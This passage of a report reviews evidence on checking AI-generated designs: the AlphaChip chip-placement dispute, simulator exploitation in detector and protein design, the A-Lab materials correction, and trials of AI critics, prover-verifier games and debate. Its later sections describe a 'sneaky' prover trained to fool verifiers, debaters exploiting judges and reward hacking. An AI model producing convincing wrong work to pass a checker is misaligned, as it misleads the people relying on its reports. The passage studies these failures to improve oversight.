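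One possible remedy is to learn the score from experts' layouts instead of writing it by hand. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes this approach as well suited to chip placement.

### Comparisons inside Google

The best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind test that Google ran in May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe in their reply. It compared AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties.

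This test used the full private method on the blocks it was built for, and it judged final results instead of proxy scores. However, Google hasn't published the layouts or named the tools, and says that the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. Outsiders can't check whether Google's engineers used the commercial tools well. (Cadence later gave UCSD permission to publish the scripts for its software.)

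Another group at Google, which also had access to TPU blocks, found in its unpublished study *Stronger Baselines* that annealing usually did better than AlphaChip. A Google committee blocked publication because it judged that the experiments didn't support the study's claims. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the study had reported. Nobody outside Google can settle the dispute, because outsiders don't have the TPU blocks.

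The blind test and the UCSD results could both be right. AlphaChip may do well on new TPU blocks after training on similar ones, and worse on unfamiliar designs. Markov suggests it may be most useful for successive revisions of the same design. The private method may also differ from the public one. For example, Google now recommends a newer program for placing standard cells, which Cheng and colleagues left out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the method from the 2021 paper. Their results are strong evidence about how the published method performs on public designs, but weaker evidence about what Google uses today.

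### Use in working chips

Google has used AlphaChip in designing several generations of its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the sixth-generation Trillium and seven in Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) adds that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

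A layout in a working chip has met demanding requirements for wiring and timing. But the human layouts in the same chip have met them too, and annealing or commercial software might have done better on the same blocks. So production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts work, but it doesn't show that the method beats the alternatives. OpenAI cited the same kind of evidence in November 2026, when it reported that its models had optimised circuits in its Jalapeño chip.

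Google reports one comparison from production, in which AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on average than the TPU design team's, by a margin that grew over three chip generations. This is evidence that AlphaChip can match experts, although Google chose which blocks to compare and hasn't released them.

Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts on unimportant blocks to promote its own method. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project, and they say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Neither side has published data on how engineers chose between layouts, but the rise from 10 layouts to 25 suggests that the engineers found the method useful.

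### The journals and the missing benchmarks

*Nature* announced in September 2023 that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. That same month, Kahng retracted his favourable 2021 commentary in the journal. The investigation ended in April 2024, when an editor told the Google researchers that there was "little that actually needs correcting", according to Goldie and colleagues. *Nature* then published an addendum with more details of the method, including the starting positions, and removed its warning. The outcome means that the editors saw no need to retract the paper, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison with other tools on public designs.

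Markov's critique in *Communications of the ACM* is also under investigation. It combines the first UCSD replication with *Stronger Baselines* and accuses the Google researchers of misreporting and selective reporting, which they deny. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that the article disclosed neither fact. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the magazine, has attached an expression of concern and is investigating the article's content and disclosures. This weakens the article as an independent review, but it doesn't affect UCSD's measurements.

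Kahng also has a stake in the comparison, as the senior author of the paper that introduced RePlAce. But RePlAce didn't produce the shortest wires on any of UCSD's designs. Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have replicated UCSD's annealing results.

Google could answer many of the remaining questions by running its current method on public designs. A reporter for Communications of the ACM asked Google for such results and didn't get any (*Updates Spark Uproar*, 2024). Goldie and colleagues say they have already published results on Ariane and on a set of designs from a 2015 contest. Markov objects that the contest designs contain only a handful of macros each, too few to test macro placement properly.

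The comparison depends heavily on which designs are tested. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University calculated from UCSD's earlier data that AlphaChip needs 35% more wire than RePlAce on average across 18 chips. In UCSD's second study, the difference ranges from 9% less wire to 33% more. The second study's 45 nm and 7 nm designs and its test scripts are public, but as of 2026 Google has not published results for its production version on those designs.

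## Physical tests of AI-designed experiments, molecules and devices

Google and UCSD could run every chip layout through routing software and measure the wires, but no program can test a new molecule or a new kind of detector as reliably. Someone has to build and measure these designs, which is why Google DeepMind calls the best materials from its own search system leads rather than final results.

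Building designs is slow, so AI systems mostly search using a *simulator*, which calculates a design's behaviour from physical laws, or a *predictor*, a model that has learned from earlier results. Both make mistakes, and a search can end up favouring designs that score well because of those mistakes.

### How a search finds a predictor's mistakes

Suppose a device has one setting, *x*, that can go from 0 to 6, and its true performance is 6*x* − *x*². Engineers have measured its performance only at 0, 1 and 2. They use the best-fitting straight line, 4*x* + ⅓, to predict performance.

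| Setting | True performance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 (measured) | 5 | 4.3 |
| 2 (measured) | 8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 0 | 24.3 |

The line is never wrong by more than 0.7 at the measured settings, but a program that maximises the prediction will choose 6, where the device does nothing. This happens even without any information about where the line is wrong, because settings that the line overrates get high scores and the search picks them. Luck inflates a winner's score in much the same way, but here a second run of the predictor would repeat the error.

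One defence is to keep the search close to measured settings. If it may go only one unit beyond them, it picks 3, which happens to be the best setting. If the best setting had been 5, the same limit would have excluded it.

Another defence subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the prediction. If *d* is the distance from the nearest measurement, a penalty of 2*d*² also leads the search to 3. A penalty of 3*d* fails because the prediction rises by 4 per unit, faster than the penalty, so the search goes to 6 again.

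A second predictor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Three lines, each drawn through two of the three measurements, predict 20, 24 and 30 at a setting of 6. Their disagreement is a sign that the predictions may be unreliable, but even the lowest is far above the true value of zero. All three rest on the assumption that performance changes linearly with the setting. A simulator based on the device's physics might not depend on that assumption.

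*Offline model-based optimisation* is the general problem of finding a better design using only a fixed set of past results. In 2021 Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed *conservative objective models*, which learn to give low scores to the unfamiliar designs that a search would otherwise move towards. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) then compared the available methods on a common set of tasks. Simple methods did comparatively well, including one that repeatedly changed a design to raise its predicted score. The comparison left open how to choose a method and its settings without running new experiments. In the example, the three measurements do not determine whether the penalty should be 2*d*² or 3*d*.

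*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) approaches the problem through ranking. Wrong scores can still guide a search if they put the designs in the right order. The straight line orders designs correctly from 0 to 3 and fails only further out.

### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as black-hole mergers, by comparing laser light from two 4-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of its lasers and mirrors. They started from a grid of optical parts, the smallest version of which has up to 187 adjustable numbers. Changing these numbers turns the grid into different detectors, including Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current design.

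A physics simulator called Finesse scored each candidate by calculating the faintest wave the detector could register at each of 100 frequencies and combining the results. Penalties lowered the score if too much laser power passed through a mirror or reached the light sensors. Other limits, such as how heavy a mirror could be, followed the plans for Voyager.

When the score used fewer frequencies, the search exploited it by placing very narrow resonances exactly on the tested frequencies. The detector would have been sensitive at those frequencies and much less sensitive between them. Using 100 frequencies made this harder. Scoring the finished design at frequencies between the original ones would directly check for any remaining exploit of this kind.

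For comparison, Krenn and colleagues also tuned more than 50 parameters of Voyager separately for each purpose. Otherwise, a new arrangement might have outperformed Voyager only because its settings were better suited to the chosen frequencies. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

The text reports 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager, but its breakdown by purpose adds up to 59, the number in the accompanying figure. Krenn and colleagues have published the collection online. For supernovae, the best design was up to 4 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, but only 1.6 times as sensitive on average across the target frequencies. For the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the average gain was 4.1 times. A detector that can detect events 4.1 times as far away covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space, so it should observe roughly 69 times as many events.

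### Working out why the detectors perform

The raw designs were too complicated to understand, so Krenn and colleagues simplified them:

1. Software set each mirror or beamsplitter to let through as much light as possible, or as little as possible. If sensitivity barely changed, the part wasn't doing much and the new setting stayed.
2. The software removed gaps between parts if they made no difference either.
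3. The researchers replaced sections that carried almost none of the signal with plain lasers.
4. They tuned the remaining parts again and looked for familiar components, such as filters and amplifiers.

Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. The one for supernovae contains a pair of 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser beam to move. To find out what this movement did, they gave the mirrors infinite mass in the simulator, so that light could no longer move them. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew this effect, called an optical spring, from LIGO's layout, but the search had found a new way to use it.

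An explanation like this makes a simulator error less likely, because physicists can check the mechanism against what they know. But simplifying can change the design. For neutron-star mergers, Krenn and colleagues explain a simplified version that is half as sensitive as the one the search found.

The explanations also don't cover physics that the simulation left out. The main comparisons include laser and quantum noise, but not thermal noise from the jitter of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short gaps between light mirrors. The search had not penalised short gaps. The team raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and tuned the designs again. The all-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full advantage at low frequencies.

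All the evidence so far comes from simulation. Krenn and colleagues say the designs still need detailed study of whether operators could control them and how much imperfection they tolerate. Several designs use two lasers that must stay precisely in step. This may be difficult with current technology, although splitting the light of one laser could avoid the problem.

### Radio circuits that were built and measured

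Radio-frequency circuits are small enough for a research group to have them manufactured. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University trained a neural network to predict how arbitrary metal shapes on a chip would carry high-frequency signals. The group searched for designs using the network instead of electromagnetic simulation, which is much slower. It then had some of the resulting circuits manufactured, including an amplifier, and measured them.

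Such a measurement includes any physics that the network may have got wrong, but only for the chips, frequencies and temperatures tested. The evolved tone detector, for example, worked on the chip its designer used but became unreliable when a window was open.

### Protein binders: many designs and a quick test

In protein design, laboratories can test hundreds of candidates and compare the results with the computer's predictions. A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a molecule involved in disease. Designers usually rank candidates with a *structure predictor* such as AlphaFold, which predicts how the binder and its target fit together and gives each prediction a confidence score. They make only the highest-scoring candidates.

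*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which two Claude models designed proteins to bind given targets. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran public design software and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories made the designs without further selection. One target clumped together during testing, so the results cover the other 15. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound.

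Ranking the designs by computer score helped identify binders. In the three main campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs. Shanehsazzadeh also measured *average precision*, which is the share of designs that bound among those ranked at or above each binder, averaged over all the binders. It was 0.52 for the computer scores, and a random order would have given about 0.31.

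But the scores gave little warning when a whole target was going to fail.

| Target | Designs that bound | Median computer score |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 54 of 90 | 0.72 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 | 0.72 |
| BBF-14, 15-PGDH and MBP together | 4 of 210 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

None of the 90 designs for binding MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it. A known MBP binder did bind in the same test, so the test was working. Among the designs that bound to other targets, higher scores were only weakly related to tighter binding.

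The scores were weak partly because the models had already used them to discard low-scoring designs, which left the remaining scores close together. Anthropic's ranking score had an average precision of 0.65 on an earlier collection of 3,532 tested designs, 11% of which had bound. That collection is part of the data behind Overath and colleagues' *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025). Anthropic had also used the same collection to choose the score, so 0.65 may slightly overstate how well it performs.

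Seven predictors not used in the ranking score did somewhat better on Claude's designs, at 0.57. That fits the idea that an outside scorer detects errors the search exploited, but averaging seven predictors instead of three could also explain it.

### When predictors disagree

Requiring several predictors to agree can discard most of the good designs. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors on an older set of designs that a laboratory had tested without first filtering them through AlphaFold. It selected each predictor's top 1% of designs and counted the true binders among them.

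The predictors found largely different binders, and no single score was best for every target. Few binders ranked in the top 1% for several predictors. Selecting every design that at least one predictor ranked highly found many more binders, but would have given the laboratory more designs to test. The designs came from a pre-AlphaFold method, so the overlap may be different for designs from newer methods.

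### Comparing success rates

Published success rates for designed protein binders vary widely. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports 10% to 100%, depending on the target. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports 63.5% for one target. For antibodies, which are harder to design, *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target* cites rates from 0.1% to 39% and notes that studies define a hit differently. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, a 2026 preprint, still says that most designs fail in the laboratory.

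How designs are selected for testing also affects the success rate. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* describes an open competition to design proteins that bind the cancer-related protein EGFR. The competition received over 1,800 entries and tested 601, so the success rate among the tested designs doesn't describe all the entries.

Shanehsazzadeh's comparison with such competitions avoids one of these problems, because the same laboratory tested both sets of designs. Claude's designs bound more often than the competition entries on four of six targets. On the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Counting hits exactly as the organisers did would lower Claude's count from 28 to 23. The difference on the other two targets could easily be due to chance. Claude also had access to the published results of four of the competitions, which the original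 entrants did not have.

A drug must do more than bind to its target. Nobody tested whether Claude's binders change their targets' activity, and nobody determined the binders' actual structures. A binder may also attach to the wrong protein. NVIDIA tested its designs against 127 targets and found unintended matches for every target.

### Mistakes in reading the measurement

Even a physical test needs interpretation. Both of Anthropic's laboratories mostly used a sensor that detects material gathering on a surface. When a protein binds, the signal rises along a curve, then falls gradually after the protein supply stops. A change in the liquid can also shift the signal, but it does so in a sudden square step.

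One laboratory classed a design for VEGF-A as a weak binder, but the design's signal was a square step and the other laboratory saw no binding. Anthropic counted it as a failure. Another design appeared to bind the Nipah protein, but the same steps appeared with an unrelated protein. Software that checks only whether the signal grows with concentration could accept both designs as binders.

The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured, compared with about 62% expected by chance given how often each reported binding. They attached the proteins to the sensor in different ways, so a shared error was less likely than in two repeats of one test. Anthropic wrote its rule for combining the laboratories' results after seeing them, but it released the data, so anyone can recalculate the labels.

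### The A-Lab's new materials

A dispute over the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was about how to interpret measurements. The A-Lab chooses recipes with machine learning, then mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products with little human help. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

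The A-Lab identified its products by *X-ray diffraction*. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose angles depend on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models predicted which crystals were in each sample from its pattern. Another program then ran *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target material appeared to make up more than half the sample, the A-Lab recorded a success.

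Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one of the following problems in 35 of the 36 compounds the original paper classed as full successes.

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
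| Fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| Compound already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common problem was that a predicted compound could look new when it was an ordered version of a known one. This can happen because calculations usually give each atom a fixed place, while in many real crystals two metals share the same places at random.

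Leeman and colleagues give the example of Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The predicted ordering of its metals should have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, but the peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms also matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a type of mixture chemists have studied for years. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The sample's 4.203 is about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected for a mixture with one nickel atom to three magnesium atoms.

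Another compound's order depends on the positions of its tin and antimony atoms, which have 50 and 51 electrons and so scatter X-rays almost equally. Because the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical X-ray patterns, better software wouldn't have been enough to tell them apart, and a different kind of measurement is needed.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they say their own fits could be improved. They don't rule out that someone could make the ordered materials by another route.

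### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Dairaghi (2026) reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that *Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In the correction, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it was in the training data. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 and called four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed this work. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

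The corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. That answers Leeman and colleagues' most common objection, but it changes the claim from discovering new materials to making requested compounds. A robot that can do this is useful even if chemists made the same compounds decades ago.

Researchers still disagree about some of the products. Szymanski and colleagues say each of the 36 patterns fits only if the target compound is included, whereas Leeman and colleagues explain several of them with other known compounds.

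### Why a repeated automatic reading is risky

The A-Lab kept trying recipes for a target until its software reported success or it ran out of options. It tried 353 recipes, about six per target. Suppose the software wrongly reports success for 3% of failed recipes. Six independent attempts at an impossible target would then have a 17% chance of producing at least one false success. The search would end there, without triggering a recheck.

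A misreading can also affect later experiments, because the A-Lab records the reactions it infers and uses them to choose new recipes. A person who checks only the final list may miss this effect.

One remedy is to let the software report more than one possible answer. *Dara* (2025), a newer program for reading X-ray patterns, searches through all plausible combinations of crystals. If several fit, it lists them so that an expert or a further measurement can settle which is right. This takes more time per sample, which may be a drawback for a laboratory that Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes as about 100 times faster than a human researcher.

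### Testing in stages

Most teams can't build every candidate, so they start with cheap tests and keep the more expensive ones for the survivors.

| Stage | Example of cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | About $2.50 per candidate crystal identified | Behaviour unlike the training data |
| Physics simulation | Often days for one crystal | Effects left out, such as thermal noise |
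| Small experiment | About $100 per protein | Misread signals, and problems that appear only in a full system |
| Full build | A detector with kilometre-long arms | Rare conditions and slow wear |

The crystal figures are from Dairaghi, and the $2.50 excludes the cost of the computers. The protein figure is a rough estimate from a blog post, *VHH design competition results and easymosaic*. If that estimate is about right, laboratory work isn't always the expensive stage. Anthropic allowed $10,000 of computing for a campaign on a single target, or about $333 for each of the 30 designs.

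In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 candidates are good. A predictor that costs $1 per candidate keeps 1,000, including 80 of the good ones. A simulation that costs $20 per candidate then narrows these to 100, including 60 good ones, which are all tested in the laboratory for $500 each. The total is $80,000, while testing all 10,000 in the laboratory would cost $5 million.

The saving depends on the stages making different mistakes. If the predictor was trained on the same simulator used in the next stage, a design that exploits the simulator's errors will probably pass both. With enough such designs, they could fill most of the 100 places in the laboratory.

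A small experiment can test one risky part of a design as large as a gravitational-wave detector. Some of Krenn and colleagues' designs need a pair of closely spaced mirrors that operates close to instability, and other physicists have already run such a pair even closer to instability. That makes this part more believable, but it doesn't test how the part would interact with the rest of the detector.

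Wrong rejections are much harder to notice. In the example, 40 of the 9,900 rejected designs are good, so a laboratory that tested 100 rejects at random would probably find none of them. Measuring how many good designs a filter loses requires a large set of designs that a laboratory tested without applying that filter first. The set that Liu and colleagues used meets this condition for AlphaFold, but not for any selection its designers had already made by other means.

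## Trials of AI reviewers that help people check

Even a careful measurement may need a person to interpret it, and most code, circuits and papers still go to a human reviewer at some point. A second AI model can help that reviewer by criticising the design, testing it or explaining how it works. This is worthwhile only if the faults the model finds justify the time people spend on its false alarms.

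### Critique models

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, was an early example. It reads a programming question and an answer, quotes suspicious lines and describes what is wrong with them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew what was wrong with it, so they could tell which critiques had found the bug.
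3. Another model learned to predict these rankings.
4. CriticGPT practised writing critiques that this model would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but caught only about as many bugs. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

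McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged.

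### Training solutions to be checkable

Another approach is to train the design model to produce work that is easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school mathematics problems with known answers. A model rewarded only for right answers solved more problems, but people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging its work.

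Prover-verifier training alternates between training two models. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger prover then trains in two roles. The "helpful" role rewards correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" role rewards wrong solutions that it accepts. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solutions.

Over several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked when the verifier had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training computation. At 1/10,000 the training became unstable, so the method may fail when the checker is much weaker than the designer.

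*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a separate model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions were easier to follow and no less accurate, but the study leaves a full test with people to future work.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when one of the models points it out.

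*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on whether reading a debate between AIs improves human judgment. People in the debate group chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

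These percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Guessing would have been right half the time. When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could also be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI critics on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit with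 less computation.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

### Whether people check better with help

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in small programs. Twenty-nine professional developers then reviewed the programs with no help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

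In a trial by Tufano and colleagues, developers found a median of 50% of the problems planted in code, both with ChatGPT's reviews and without them. The reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added little. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than developers working without the reviews, but no more serious ones. Even a complete list of the planted problems saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. The researchers suggest showing people the automatic review only after they have written their own.

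*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, teams using ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead 37%. The teams without AI also found about 0.7 more major errors per team than the teams using ChatGPT as an assistant.

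Both trials used versions of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, so current models might help more. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of code-review agents, still cites the trial with 29 developers as its evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

AI help worked better in a trial on court files. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. On three of the required checks, such as the date of the last payment, people using it made 47% to 62% fewer errors. Reviews were also 24% to 34% faster, although the time saving wasn't statistically significant for two checks. The assistant cited its evidence, and looking up a cited date is probably easier than deciding whether a comment about a program is right.

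Companies testing AI reviewers have mostly measured how long reviews take. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a trial of an AI code reviewer with over 200 engineers at the Indian company Tata 1mg. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that review time per pull request fell by 23%, but the published results don't show whether the engineers caught as many bugs. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), showing AI-written fixes to reviewers lengthened reviews by 5.5%. The delay disappeared when the tool showed the fixes to the code's author and kept them collapsed for reviewers.

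There is hardly any evidence of this kind for circuits. *WIP: Chat-Debugging* (2026) reports that a language model gave one student more confidence in debugging electronics. A controlled trial with more students is under way. Zheng and colleagues list human effort among the things that studies of AI in circuit verification still need to measure properly.

### How much current reviewers miss

In tests, newer models have mostly worked without a person to assist. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave three Claude models 90 patches for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stronger tests and a recheck of every label showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the project and run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong patch at two settings for how much work they do before answering.

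| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much less common. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

Suppose 167 of 1,000 patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong, which is about the share of such Django patches that the stronger tests reject. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong patches and 91% of the correct ones would let through 75 wrong patches and 758 correct ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from about 17% before review to 9% of those accepted, which may be good value at under nine cents per Opus review. But relying on such a reviewer as the only check would be risky.

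These miss rates may be too high. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original problem report may not require what the stronger test checks. Without those 32, the data do not support the finding that more effort helps.

AI reviewers of scientific papers have a similar mix of strengths and gaps. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so leaving out weaker points may have raised the AI reviewers' percentage. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers.

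How much AI reviewers help also depends on the kind of fault. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared Claude agents with graduate students who had reviewed one another's projects. The agents caught programming errors that the students missed, but were worse at interpreting statistics.

### Blind spots that reviewers share

Two AI reviewers may miss the same faults. If each of two checkers misses a fraction *p* of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

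*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table applies it to 1,000 faults, of which the first checker misses 100.

| Correlation | Faults both miss | First checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 (1%) | 90 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 55 (5.5%) | 45 of 100 |
| 1 (errors coincide) | 100 (10%) | 0 of 100 |

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On average, the two picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline rate or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so two strong reviewers may have a larger share of their errors in common than two weak ones.

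Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some confident mistakes that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but in one comparison both models got only 12 questions wrong, too few for a statistically significant result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models in the vote may explain part of that gap, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

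*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula equates *n* correlated votes to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between votes. Nine judges are worth two independent votes if ρ is about 0.44. If two checkers with that correlation each missed 10% of faults, about 5% of faults would get past both.

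A second AI reviewer can be worth having because it may catch errors that the first one misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper. Combining the systems' reports also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

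A second review pass may also help, but the evidence is weak. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports that one pass caught 14 of 24 planted code defects and two passes caught 22. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for related defects.

AI reviewers may also repeat one another more than people do. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers. This suggests that a second AI reviewer would add fewer new points than a second person. The overlap doesn't directly measure shared blind spots, since two good reviewers should both notice an obvious fault.

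### Could training reward convincing errors?

A model that earns rewards for convincing a checker may learn to be convincing even when it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by rewarding a prover only for its score from the verifier. Against some of the smaller verifiers, it learned to get high scores while solving fewer than 20% of the problems correctly. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

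The sneaky prover is meant to expose such errors so that the next verifier can learn from them. Later verifiers took longer to fool, and the larger ones withstood every attack tried after the first round. But Kirchner and colleagues couldn't test every possible attack, and their training method requires problems with known answers, which new designs usually lack.

Debate offers a different defence, because an opponent can win by exposing a convincing error. Training models this way has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and another in which debate training produced less reward hacking than standard training with AI feedback.

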